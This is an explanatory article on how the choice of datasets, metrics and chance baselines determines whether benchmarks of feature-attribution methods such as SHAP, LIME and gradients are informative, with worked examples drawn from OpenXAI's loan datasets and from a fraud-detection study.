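# Which datasets make benchmarks of explanation methods informative

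## How explanation methods are compared on a dataset

An explanation method takes a trained machine-learning model and returns an account of what the model's outputs depend on. This account is usually a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its part in one prediction. If a bank's model predicts that an applicant will default on a loan, an attribution might give missed payments a large positive number and income a small negative one. Researchers have proposed dozens of such methods over roughly the past decade.

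Explanation methods often explain the same prediction differently. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work, and 21 had often encountered such disagreements. One interviewee recalled a loan denial where one explanation showed a bankruptcy counting towards the denial and another showed it counting against the denial.

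A benchmark tests every explanation method under the same conditions, using a fixed set of datasets, models and metrics, and is meant to show which methods deserve trust. How much it can show depends heavily on the datasets. The easiest way to see why is to follow one comparison from the raw data to the ranking.

### The model and the methods

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) built *OpenXAI*, an open-source benchmark whose datasets include HELOC, which contains 9,871 applications for a home equity line of credit. Each row describes one applicant with 23 features and a label that records whether the applicant repaid within two years. They trained a small neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units on this dataset, and it predicted the label correctly for about 74 per cent of the test rows. They then ran six attribution methods on 1,000 of those rows.

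The simplest explanation method is the gradient, the derivative of the model's output with respect to each feature, which measures how fast the output changes when that feature changes slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the row. Input times gradient multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, so a feature with a value near zero gets a small score even if its derivative is large.

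Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a reference input r to the row x, then multiplies by the distance covered:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(r + α(x − r))/∂xᵢ dα

LIME needs no access to the model's internals. It makes many altered copies of the row and records the model's output for each. It then fits a linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original row, and returns the linear model's coefficients.

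Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games. Imagine revealing the applicant's features to the model one at a time and noting how far each revelation moves the output. The answer depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over every order R:

φᵢ = (1/d!) Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)]

Here d is the number of features, S_R is the set of features revealed before feature i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. With 23 features there are about 8.4 million possible sets S, so people use approximations, known collectively as SHAP. OpenXAI uses KernelSHAP, a variant of LIME with weights chosen so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values. Agarwal and colleagues ran it with 500 samples per row.

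Two more methods, both for neural networks, appear often outside loan data. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back to the features. Grad-CAM, which is for image models, uses gradients to weight the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and enlarges the result into a coarse heat map over the image.

### The reference value

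Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values all need a stand-in for a missing feature, because a network trained on 23 inputs cannot run on 22. This stand-in is usually called a baseline input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists zero, the population mean, and values drawn from the training data as common choices.

The choice of comparison group can change which feature contributes most to an explanation. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) uses the same model to compare one simulated applicant with two groups. The applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 per cent of the available revolving credit. Delinquency contributed most to the gap in score when the comparison was with a broad sample of applicants who had only just passed. When the comparison was with passing applicants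 who had more similar delinquency histories and used 27 per cent of their credit on average, revolving credit contributed most.

### Two explanations of one prediction

Suppose a model's risk score is 3 × credit utilisation + 2 × missed payments − 1 × age of the credit file, with every feature on a scale from 0 to 1. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) note in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that for a linear model like this one, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the applicant's value minus the average, when missing features are replaced by their averages.

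| Feature | Applicant | Average | Gradient | Input times gradient | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Missed payments | 0.7 | 0.1 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Age of file | 0.1 | 0.4 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

Utilisation ranks first by gradient and last by Shapley value, and both are computed correctly. A change in utilisation would move this score more than an equal change in any other feature, but the applicant's utilisation is exactly average, so it explains none of the difference between this score and an average applicant's. The two methods also give file age opposite signs. Its gradient is −1 because an older file lowers the risk, while its Shapley value is positive because this file is younger than average, which raises the risk.

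### Scoring the explanations

Some metrics compare two attributions with each other. Top-k agreement is the share of the k highest-scored features, by size and ignoring sign, that both have in common:

agreement(a, b) = |top-k(a) ∩ top-k(b)| / k

For the gradient and the Shapley value with k = 2 it is 1/2, since only missed payments appears in both pairs. Spearman rank correlation uses the whole order. With gᵢ for the difference between the two ranks of feature i, and no ties, it is

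r = 1 − 6 Σ gᵢ² / (d(d² − 1))

which here gives 1 − 36/24 = −0.5, on a scale from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (the same order). Neither number measures faithfulness, the match between an explanation and what the model in fact depends on, unless one of the two attributions is already known to be right.

Other metrics go back to the model. The deletion score replaces the top-ranked features one after another with a neutral value and averages the model's output along the way:

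deletion = (1/L) Σ f(x₍ₖ₎), for k = 1 to L

where x₍ₖ₎ is the row with its top k features replaced. A low score is good, because removing features that matter should bring the output down quickly. The applicant above starts at 2.8. Replacing two features with their averages in the gradient's order gives outputs of 2.8 and 1.6, a score of 2.2; the Shapley order gives 1.6 and 1.3, a score of 1.45. The Shapley value wins.

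The prediction gap alters features only slightly. It adds a little random noise to the top k and measures how far the output moves on average:

gap = E[ |f(x) − f(x̃)| ]

where x̃ is the noisy row and a larger gap is better. (A companion version adds noise to the unimportant features instead, and there a smaller gap is better.) With k = 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.1, the gradient's choice of utilisation moves the score by 0.24 on average and the Shapley choice of missed payments by 0.16. Now the gradient wins. Equal noise on every feature makes the prediction gap a test of slope, while replacement by the average makes deletion a test of distance from the average, and each method does well on the test that resembles its own definition.

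Another weakness of deletion is that it can create records no applicant could have. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that this happens when only one of utilisation, balance and credit limit is replaced, because utilisation is the ratio of balance to credit limit. The model never trained on such records, so its output for them may mean little.

Stability asks whether the explanation holds still when the row barely changes. In the version that Agarwal and colleagues call relative input stability,

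RIS = (‖x‖ / ‖e(x)‖) × max ‖e(x) − e(x̃)‖ / ‖x − x̃‖

where e(x) is the attribution for row x and the maximum runs over close neighbours x̃ that get the same predicted class. Lower is better. A procedure that returned the same list for every applicant would score perfectly, so stability says nothing about faithfulness on its own.

### From single rows to a ranking

A benchmark scores each explanation method on many rows and averages the scores. On the HELOC network, SmoothGrad had the highest average prediction gap, 0.082, followed by the gradient and LIME at 0.081 and Integrated Gradients at 0.079. Input times gradient and SHAP scored much lower, at 0.046 and 0.044.

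Those last two figures are hard to interpret without a random baseline, which is obtained by drawing attributions at random and scoring them exactly like the others. On HELOC the baseline scored 0.042, with a standard error of 0.002, so SHAP did about as well as chance. For top-k agreement, the baseline can be calculated directly. A random list of k features out of d shares, on average, a fraction k/d of its entries with any other list of k features, which is 0.22 for the top 5 of 23 features. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) go beyond comparing averages. They pair each method's score on an image with the random score on the same image and apply a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which does not assume normally distributed scores.

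Much of the difference in scores on HELOC probably reflects what the metric measures, so it would be rash to conclude that SHAP fails on loan data. Agarwal and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients without its multiplying factor (xᵢ − rᵢ), which leaves an averaged slope. SmoothGrad and the gradient are also slopes, and LIME estimates one by sampling close to the row. The two methods near the floor are the two that estimate contributions, so the ranking splits the methods as the example of the invented applicant would lead us to expect. The order is different on stability. Integrated Gradients had the best RIS, 2.47 on a logarithmic scale, whereas LIME, among the leaders on the prediction gap, had 10.42, not far from the random baseline's 11.74.

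Averages can also hide how much the ranking of methods changes from image to image. Gevaert and colleagues measure the consistency of these rankings with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 when a metric ranks the methods in the same order on every image and 0 when the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. For a pair of methods, they also report the share of images on which one beats the other, because a large lead in the average can come from a minority of images.

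### Explaining the model and explaining the data

Everything above concerns which features a model's output depends on. These may differ from the features that carry information about the outcome in the world. Agarwal and colleagues give a simple example in which a dataset's labels depend only on features A and B, but the trained model relies on C and D, which are correlated with A and B, and still predicts well. An explanation that names C and D is right about the model but wrong about the data. A benchmark that uses A and B as its answer key would mark this explanation as a failure, even though it is faithful to the model.

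Shapley values can be used for either question, depending on how v(S) treats the missing features. The version Chen and colleagues call interventional fills them in without regard to the known features. The version they call observational averages over the values that tend to occur with the known features. Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores a second feature, x₂. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the applicant has the value 1 on each. The interventional Shapley values are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. In the observational version, learning x₂ alone raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8, and learning it after x₁ adds nothing, so x₂ gets the average of 0.8 and 0, which is 0.4, and x₁ gets 0.6.

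Chen and colleagues found the same effect in real data. They trained a linear model on health-survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional value was zero, but its observational value was not, because body mass index correlates with features the model uses.

"True to the Model or True to the Data?" argues that the choice between interventional and observational Shapley values should depend on the purpose of the explanation. One experiment used a loan model trained on LendingClub data and set up to ten of each applicant's top-ranked features to their averages. The predicted odds of default fell much further when the features were ranked by interventional values. This is close to guaranteed for a linear model, because those values measure exactly the effect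 of moving a feature to its average. In a second experiment, which simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, ranking by observational values recovered more of the 40.

A metric meant to test explanations of a model can unintentionally measure something else. In Remove and Retrain, for example, researchers delete the top-ranked features and train a new model on what is left. Gevaert and colleagues leave it out of their benchmark because the new model can use other parts of the input, so the score no longer concerns the model being explained.

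### No correct attribution to check against

For an ordinary trained model, nobody knows the correct attribution. Gevaert and colleagues give this as the reason it is so hard to establish which methods work best, and Krishna and colleagues make the same point about most real applications. Using a model simple enough to read in full does not always solve the problem. Agarwal and colleagues trained a logistic regression on HELOC and took its coefficients as the correct attribution. The gradient then scored a perfect 1.000 on top-k agreement, averaged over values of k, against 0.195 for SHAP and 0.149 for the random baseline. If they had instead multiplied each coefficient by the feature's difference from its average, exact Shapley values of the model's log odds would have scored perfectly and the gradient would have scored lower. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free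 of assumptions, and the choice of a correct attribution seems to depend on assumptions too.

Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, still finds too few benchmark datasets with precise annotations of the expected explanation, and warns that good results on substitute measures such as stability do not always mean that an explanation is correct. Some researchers avoid this problem by building datasets for which the correct explanation is known. On other datasets, researchers test explanations indirectly by changing a few values in a row and observing how the model's output changes. If, on most rows, changing one small set of features affects the output about as much as changing any other, a careful attribution and a random one will get nearly the same score.

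## What makes a dataset informative

A dataset is informative when a more faithful explanation method is likely to score higher on it than a less faithful one. Strictly speaking, the term describes a dataset together with a model and a metric, because the loan applications in HELOC can be informative with one model and metric and useless with another.

### Four tests

A dataset passes the separation test if methods get clearly different scores on it, and the repeatability test if the methods rank in the same order when researchers redraw the rows from the same source. It passes the validity test if the explanation that better matches what the model depends on gets the higher score, and the transfer test if the result holds on other datasets. Passing one test does not guarantee passing another.

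Suppose method A beats method B by 0.5 on one row in ten and loses by 0.03 on the other nine. A's average lead is 0.023. But in a sample of 20 rows, A leads only if the sample includes at least two of the rare rows, which happens about 61 per cent of the time, so a second sample of 20 could easily reverse the order. With 1,000 rows, A would almost always lead, although B would still give the better explanation on nine rows out of ten.

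In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested whether metrics rank explanation methods consistently across real images. Following a method from psychological testing, they treated each image as a rater that ranks the explanation methods, and used Krippendorff's α to measure how far the raters agree. They compared four attribution methods with an edge detector, which ignores the network, using a network that classified the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset with 86 per cent accuracy. They found that the metrics could be unreliable from one image to the next, and warned that the resulting rankings of methods can be untrustworthy. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) argues that a ranking which stays the same on all or most test images will very probably hold for new images. That is a good argument for repeatability, but it covers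 transfer only if the new images resemble the old ones.

Tomsett and colleagues point out that a metric must give repeatable results to be valid, but that repeatability is not enough. The Remove and Retrain metric is an example. Its inventors reported that many popular explanation methods did no better on it than random attributions. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, by Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, traces much of this to the order in which the metric removes features. It starts with the highest positive scores, so features with large negative scores stay in the data, and the retrained model can learn from them.

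These negative scores need not be mistakes. Suppose a classifier gives each of three classes the same raw score, so each has a probability of 1/3. A feature then adds 0.5 to the raw score for "kite", 1 to that for "parachute" and nothing to the third. The probability of "kite" falls to 0.31 because the evidence for "parachute" is stronger. A correct attribution for that probability is therefore negative, even though the feature is also evidence for a kite. When Cai and colleagues removed 90 per cent of the features by absolute score, the retrained model's accuracy fell 6 per cent below its level after random removal, as one would expect from a method that finds relevant features. More images would not have solved the original problem, because the fault is in the removal rule.

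A benchmark can give valid results that don't transfer to ordinary models, and this is easiest to see when its models are built to fool explanation methods. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that scores a feature by how much knowing its value should change a guess about the model's output. In one set of experiments, the models decided by race or gender on real rows but behaved differently on artificial rows of the kind that LIME and SHAP generate. The researchers wrote the decision rules, so they knew the correct answer for the real rows. Rule of Thumb ranked the sensitive feature first for more than 89 per cent of the rows in each of ten experiments. LIME and SHAP did so for no more than 5 per cent, with one exception. Ordinary models aren't built to behave differently on artificial rows, so these results are a poor guide to how the methods compare on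 them.

Results can fail to transfer between ordinary models too. On the HELOC neural network, the gradient's average prediction gap was nearly twice SHAP's. On German Credit, another loan dataset in Agarwal and colleagues' OpenXAI, SHAP scored 0.063 and the gradient 0.056. The standard errors are 0.004, so SHAP's lead may be due to chance, but the gradient no longer has a large advantage.

OpenXAI also contains the opposite case, a result that transfers across datasets but does not separate three of the methods. When the model is a logistic regression, these three score within 0.002 of the maximum on every measure of agreement with the coefficients, on all eight datasets.

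### Evidence as a likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio puts these tests on one scale. If A beats B on a dataset, the strength of the evidence that A is more faithful is

ratio = P(A beats B, if A is more faithful) / P(A beats B, if A is not more faithful)

Multiplying the odds we gave before seeing the result by this ratio gives the odds we should hold afterwards.

On a strong dataset where the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, the ratio is 3, so a win for A moves even odds to 3:1, a probability of 75 per cent. On a weak dataset where they are 0.55 and 0.5, the ratio is 1.1, and a win moves even odds to a probability of only about 52 per cent. It would take twelve wins on independent weak datasets to match one win on the strong dataset, since 1.1¹² is about 3.1.

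A loss is also informative. On the strong dataset, method A loses with probability 0.1 if it is more faithful and 0.7 if it is not, so a loss lowers the probability that it is more faithful from 50 to 12.5 per cent. On the weak dataset, a loss lowers that probability only to about 47 per cent.

Failing any of the four tests pulls the ratio towards 1. Suppose the strong dataset has so few rows that half of its results are coin flips. The probabilities become 0.7 and 0.4, the ratio falls to 1.75, and the probability that the winner is more faithful is 64 per cent instead of 75. If the methods always tie, a tie is equally likely whichever is more faithful, so the ratio is exactly 1. If a result does not transfer, its ratio may be 3 for the claim that A is more faithful on this model but near 1 for the claim that A is more faithful in general.

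Poor validity is harder to notice. Suppose a metric resembles A's own definition so closely that A wins with probability 0.95 if it is more faithful and 0.9 if it is not. A wins by a clear margin nearly every time, and resampling the rows doesn't change the result. But the likelihood ratio is only 1.06, so a win raises the probability that A is more faithful from 50 to just 51 per cent.

Researchers seldom know these probabilities. When they know the correct explanation, they can count how often a metric ranks the better of two methods higher. Otherwise, they have to use judgement. Even a rough estimate is worth making, because it is easy to forget the denominator, which is the chance that A would have won anyway.

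### Logistic regression on HELOC

OpenXAI is a useful case because its strongest-looking scores come from logistic regression, a model that anyone can read. The model multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Agarwal and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each dataset. On HELOC, the regression predicted 72 per cent of the test labels correctly, almost as many as the network. With the regression's coefficients as the correct attribution for every row, the six methods and the random baseline scored as follows on the 1,000 test rows.

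| Method | Top-feature agreement | Position agreement | Rank correlation | Prediction gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.682 | 0.946 | 0.076 |
| Input times gradient | 0.205 | 0.029 | 0.291 | 0.046 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.029 | 0.291 | 0.045 |
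| Random | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.002 | 0.039 |

Top-feature agreement is top-k agreement averaged over several values of k. Position agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same rank in both lists. SHAP did slightly worse than random on position agreement.

The random score helps check how the researchers set k. Their appendix describes averaging over all possible values of k. With 23 features, a random list would then score the average of 1/23, 2/23 and so on up to 23/23, which is 0.52. The reported score is 0.149, so the average must cover a smaller range. The appendix also allows k to be a fraction of the number of features, rounded up, but doesn't state which fraction the experiments used. A quarter of 23 rounds up to 6, and averaging over k = 1 to 6 gives 3.5/23, or 0.152, which is close to the reported score.

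The same rule fits other datasets. It predicts 0.192 for the 13 features of Adult Income, against a reported score of 0.188, and 0.133 for the 60 columns of German Credit, against a reported 0.129. The published scores therefore almost certainly cover the top quarter of the features. SHAP's 0.195 is only slightly above chance on this measure.

The three perfect scores follow from algebra. Write the model as f(x) = σ(w·x + c), where w holds the coefficients, c is a constant and σ is the S-shaped function that turns a total into a probability. Its gradient is

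∂f/∂xᵢ = f(x)(1 − f(x)) wᵢ

The factor f(x)(1 − f(x)) is positive and is the same for every feature in a row, so the gradient ranks the features in the same order as their coefficients, with the same signs. SmoothGrad averages this factor over noisy copies of the row, and Integrated Gradients, again without its multiplying factor, averages it along a line. Neither average changes the order, so the three methods would have scored 1.000 on any applicants, including invented ones.

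LIME estimates the slopes from 1,000 noisy copies of each row, so its estimates can be wrong. Its top-feature agreement was 0.910 on HELOC, 0.999 on the COMPAS dataset of criminal records and 0.822 on the synthetic data. LIME, as configured here, is meant to recover the slopes, so these differences are evidence of how well it does this on each dataset.

SHAP measures a feature's contribution to a prediction rather than its coefficient. Its attributions are very close to those of input times gradient, and whenever it shared a top feature with the coefficients on HELOC, the signs matched. This is what we would expect if the reference value for missing features was zero. The features were scaled to run from 0 to 1, so each contribution would then be roughly a coefficient times a non-negative number. On this reading, SHAP's low score mostly reflects the difference between a coefficient and a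 contribution.

### Are the coefficients the correct answer?

Rawal and colleagues object that OpenXAI's choice of correct answer favours gradient methods and LIME, because these methods approximate the model by its local slope and so can recover the coefficients for any row. They also object that using one fixed answer for every row rewards explanations that do not vary from row to row. To illustrate, they took pairs of COMPAS defendants who received different predictions but differed in at most two features. The SHAP and Rule of Thumb scores for the altered features changed between the two defendants, while the LIME and gradient scores did not.

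A two-feature model shows the problem. Let f = 2a + b, where both features have a mean of zero. For a row with a = 0.1 and b = 3, the output is 3.2.

| Feature | Coefficient | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| b | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The coefficients rank a first, but b accounts for 3 of the 3.2 points that separate this row from the average. With k = 1 and the coefficients as the correct answer, an explanation that names b scores zero. If the contributions are the correct answer instead, the gradient scores zero.

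This disagreement persists over many rows. If a and b are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, a makes the larger contribution in about 70 per cent of rows. Even a method that computed every contribution exactly would therefore score only 0.70 against the coefficients, while the gradient would score 1 and random guessing 0.5.

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, makes a different criticism. It considers a model with two positive coefficients, the first larger than the second. Any explanation with two positive scores in that order gets full marks, whether the coefficients are 0.99 and 0.01, so that the second feature hardly matters, or 0.99 and 0.98, so that it matters almost as much as the first. This is a fair criticism of metrics that look only at ranks and signs,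 but it would apply equally if contributions were the correct answer.

Rawal and colleagues have a stake in the outcome, since they describe their own method as behaving like SHAP, but the arithmetic still holds. Their complaint that some explanations don't change from row to row is weaker, because whether they should change depends on what the user wants to know.

The best defence of OpenXAI assumes that the user wants to know which feature would move the output most if every feature changed by the same small amount. In a logistic regression, the answer for every row is the feature with the largest coefficient, so an explanation that changes from row to row gives the wrong answer to this question. Scaling the features from 0 to 1 makes the coefficients comparable, since each then measures the effect of moving a feature across its whole range. Unlike contributions, coefficients need no reference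 value. They can also be used to check software, because a gradient method that scored below 1.000 by more than rounding error would have a bug.

This defence justifies treating the coefficients as the correct answer to a question about slopes, but not using them to rank methods that estimate slopes against methods that estimate contributions. Agarwal and colleagues go too far when they present the results as a way to identify the limitations of existing methods, because SHAP would have had a low agreement score even if its contributions were exact.

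The prediction gap also puts SHAP near the bottom, but this adds little independent support. Although the metric doesn't compare explanations with the coefficients, it adds equal noise to each feature, which makes it a test of slope. On this model, it therefore measures nearly the same thing as the metric that does use the coefficients. Changing the noise can also change which method scores best. According to *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026), a suitable choice of perturbation can make the prediction gap match SHAP or LIME exactly and give that method a perfect score.

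### What the ties show

The ties at 1.000 show that all three gradient-based methods, as OpenXAI runs them, recover the order and signs of a logistic regression's coefficients. This is worth confirming because if a method meant to measure slopes failed here, it would deserve little trust on a more complicated model.

The tied scores on the logistic regression do not show that the three methods are equally faithful. The methods would have tied there whichever of them is better on other models, so the tie has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence about which is better. They did differ with a neural network on OpenXAI's synthetic dataset, where the gradient and SmoothGrad had a prediction gap of 0.116 and Integrated Gradients had one of 0.102, with standard errors of 0.004.

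The perfect scores also don't show that the gradient is more faithful than SHAP. The gradient was bound to reach 1.000, and even exact contributions would usually have scored lower, so the gradient was nearly certain to win whether or not it was more faithful. The HELOC agreement scores should therefore barely change a reader's view of which method is more faithful. Adding more loan applicants would not break the three-way tie, because that requires a model in which the relative importance of the features changes from row to row.

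## The number of features

Adding features to a dataset can make a high agreement score harder to reach by luck, because each extra feature lowers the agreement that two unrelated explanations reach by chance. Adding rows, such as more loan applicants, does not have this effect. But explanations that cover more features take more computation and are harder to test, so a dataset with more features is not always more informative.

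### Chance agreement between two lists

If two lists each contain k of a dataset's d features, chosen at random, their top-k agreement averages k/d, because each feature on one list has a probability of k/d of also being on the other. With k = 5, this is 71 per cent for a dataset with 7 features and 8 per cent for one with 60.

With 7 features, a score can also vary very little. Each list leaves out only two features, so any two lists share at least three. The full distribution follows.

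| Features shared, out of 5 | Chance with 7 features | Chance with 60 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 63.7% |
| 1 | 0 | 31.2% |
| 2 | 0 | 4.8% |
| 3 | 47.6% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 47.6% | 0.005% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 0.00002% |

Having more features makes it easier to tell a good explanation method from random guessing. For example, a method might share at least four of its top five features with the correct attribution on nine rows out of ten. Random guessing does this on 52 per cent of rows with 7 features, and on about one row in 20,000 with 60. One such success therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.7 with 7 features and about 18,000 with 60. The gain from extra features is smaller when a benchmark compares two serious methods, because most of these do better than guessing.

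On a dataset with 7 features, every explanation method's top-7 list contains all the features, so any two methods agree perfectly on which features to include. This matters in practice because the data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed typically look at the top 5 to 10 features.

Researchers can correct an agreement score for chance:

corrected agreement = (agreement − k/d) / (1 − k/d)

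After correction for chance, an agreement of 80 per cent with k = 5 becomes 0.30 with 7 features and 0.78 with 60. The correction makes the averages comparable, but with 7 features the uncorrected agreement can still only be 60, 80 or 100 per cent.

Another option is to let k grow with the number of features, for example by always taking the top quarter. Chance agreement is then 25 per cent with either 8 or 60 features. But the standard deviation of a single random comparison is 28 percentage points with 8 features and 10 with 60, so one row still gives a much noisier result on the smaller dataset.

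### Chance correlation between two rankings

*Rethinking Robustness*, a 2025 paper on evaluating feature attributions, describes top-k agreement and rank correlation as the usual ways of comparing two attributions. Spearman correlation between random rankings averages zero for any number of features, but its spread depends on d. To see why, rescale the ranks to numbers uᵢ that sum to 0 and whose squares sum to 1. The correlation is then

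r = Σ uᵢ u₍π₍ᵢ₎₎

where π is a random reordering of the features. The average of each squared term u² is 1/d, and the average product of two different terms is −1/(d(d − 1)). Since the products uᵢuⱼ over all pairs with i ≠ j sum to −1,

E[r²] = 1/d + 1/(d(d − 1)) = 1/(d − 1)

With d features, the correlation between two unrelated explanations has a standard deviation of 1/√(d − 1), which is 0.41 for 7 features and 0.13 for 60. A correlation of 0.5 or more arises by chance about 13 per cent of the time with 7 features and less than one time in 10,000 with 60.

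Averaging over many rows can make up for having few features. With 1,000 independent random rankings of 7 features, the standard deviation of the average correlation falls to 0.013. But real explanations are rarely independent from row to row. For a logistic regression, the gradient ranks the features in the same order for every applicant. If the ranking it is compared with is also fixed, all 1,000 applicants give the same correlation, and averaging them doesn't reduce the uncertainty.

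The number of features can also affect whether a method passes a sanity check. In the parameter randomisation test, researchers replace a network's trained weights with random ones and measure the rank correlation between the explanations before and after. A method fails if the correlation is high, because its explanations then barely depend on what the network learned. In their main experiments on images, Gevaert and colleagues counted an absolute correlation above 0.2 as a failure.

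Gevaert and colleagues also ran the test on four tabular datasets. The correlations were mostly very low, except on Adult Income, where they were higher but stayed below 0.25. The researchers suggest that this may be because Adult has the fewest features, though they have not tested that explanation. It is consistent with how random rankings behave. The absolute correlation between two random rankings of d features averages roughly 0.8/√(d − 1), which is 0.23 for the 13 features of Adult in OpenXAI. If researchers average the absolute correlations of individual rows, a limit of 0.2 would therefore fail a method on Adult even if its explanations had changed completely.

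### Fraud detection with 111 features

Agreement scores are easier to interpret on a dataset where explanations would rarely agree by chance. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) studied a model that predicts fraud in an online retailer's payments from 111 features. They compared LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, a method designed for models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed the six features with the largest contributions.

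| Pair of methods | Agreement | Shared features, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP and TreeInterpreter | 53.0% | 3.2 |
| LIME and SHAP | 41.0% | 2.5 |
| LIME and TreeInterpreter | 23.5% | 1.4 |
| Two random lists | 5.4% | 0.3 |

Two random lists would share three or more features only about once in 600 comparisons. On a dataset with 7 features, any two six-feature lists would share either 83 or 100 per cent of their features, so most of the differences in the table would disappear.

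The random lists in the last row assume that every feature is equally likely to appear, which was far from true. LIME used only 34 of the 111 features across all its explanations, while SHAP used 89 and TreeInterpreter 107. LIME's most common feature appeared in 89.7 per cent of transactions. If LIME includes feature i in a fraction pᵢ of its lists and another method includes it in a fraction qᵢ, unrelated lists have an expected agreement of

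(1/k) Σ pᵢqᵢ

TreeInterpreter's most common feature appeared in 45.3 per cent of its explanations. If LIME's most common feature was the same one, it alone would account for 0.897 × 0.453 / 6, or 6.8 percentage points of agreement, which is more than the 5.4 per cent for random lists.

A simple check would be to compare LIME's list for one transaction with TreeInterpreter's list for a different transaction. If the agreement stayed near 23.5 per cent, it would only show that both methods tend to list certain features whatever the transaction. The same check would help with the other pairs, although the 53 per cent agreement between SHAP and TreeInterpreter is much harder to explain this way because their lists draw on many more features.

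Some of the agreement between SHAP and TreeInterpreter could also come from shared errors, because both methods used the structure of the trees here.

### The cost of computing explanations

Computing exact Shapley values for a model with d features requires the model's output for all 2ᵈ sets of known features, which is 128 sets for 7 features, 1,048,576 for 20 and about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ for 60. A computer that produced a million model outputs per second would need about a second per row with 20 features, but more than 36,000 years with 60.

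Some models have a structure that avoids this cost. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) uses an algorithm called Tree SHAP to compute exact values for tree-based models with many features, and then measures the errors of faster approximations against them. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) does something similar with 1,000 features for product games, in which the value of a set is a product with one factor for each feature. If feature j contributes a factor aⱼ when known and bⱼ when missing, the Shapley value is

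φᵢ = (aᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ Πⱼ≠ᵢ (t aⱼ + (1 − t) bⱼ) dt

This replaces a sum over 2ᵈ sets with an integral over one variable, which a computer can approximate by evaluating the product at a few values of t.

For most other models, researchers have to sample. One way is to draw M random orders of the features and average feature i's contribution over them. If the contributions have a standard deviation of s, the standard error is s/√M. Each order requires about d model outputs, so a budget of m outputs pays for m/d orders, and

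standard error ≈ s √(d/m)

With a budget of 500, this is 0.12s for 7 features and 0.35s for 60. The contributions must also add up to the same total change in output, so with more features the average contribution tends to be smaller and the differences between neighbouring ranks tend to be harder to detect.

A benchmark that gives SHAP the same budget on every dataset can therefore give it ample samples on one and few on another. A budget of 500 is more than enough to cover all 128 sets of 7 features, but it allows only about 8 samples per feature for the 60 columns of German Credit. "Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation" tests budgets from 5 to 160 samples per feature. The error also depends on the estimator. With 40 samples per feature, the new estimator in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) has an average error up to 390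 times lower than the best earlier one. A poor score for SHAP on a dataset with many features may reflect the budget or the estimator rather than the Shapley value itself.

When a dataset has few features, such as 7, researchers can compute exact Shapley values for any model. They can then separate errors in an approximation from disagreements about what an attribution should measure.

### The cost of removing features

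Deletion can create unrealistic inputs, such as the impossible loan records, and the problem grows as researchers replace more features. For this reason, Gevaert and colleagues mask at most 15 per cent of an image in their deletion metric. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, 15 per cent is still more than 7,500 pixels.

Masking a pixel with the average value barely changes it if it was already close to average. Random values destroy more information but add sharp, unnatural contrasts. Blurring avoids those contrasts but may leave some of the original information in place.

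The choice of replacement values seems to matter more when more of the image is missing. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, deletion scores computed with average values and with random values had a correlation of 0.85. For the insertion metric, which starts with a blank image and adds the top-ranked pixels back, the correlation was 0.54. If insertion stops at the same 15 per cent, at least 85 per cent of the image is missing throughout.

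Gevaert and colleagues conclude that different ways of masking mostly give redundant information. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that rankings of explanation methods on deletion and insertion are highly sensitive to the replacement value. Both can be right, because Gevaert and colleagues correlate scores across images for one method at a time and then average over methods. If random masking raised one method's score by the same amount on every image, that method could move up the ranking without any change in its correlation. The correlations are therefore weak evidence that the ranking stays the same under different ways of masking.

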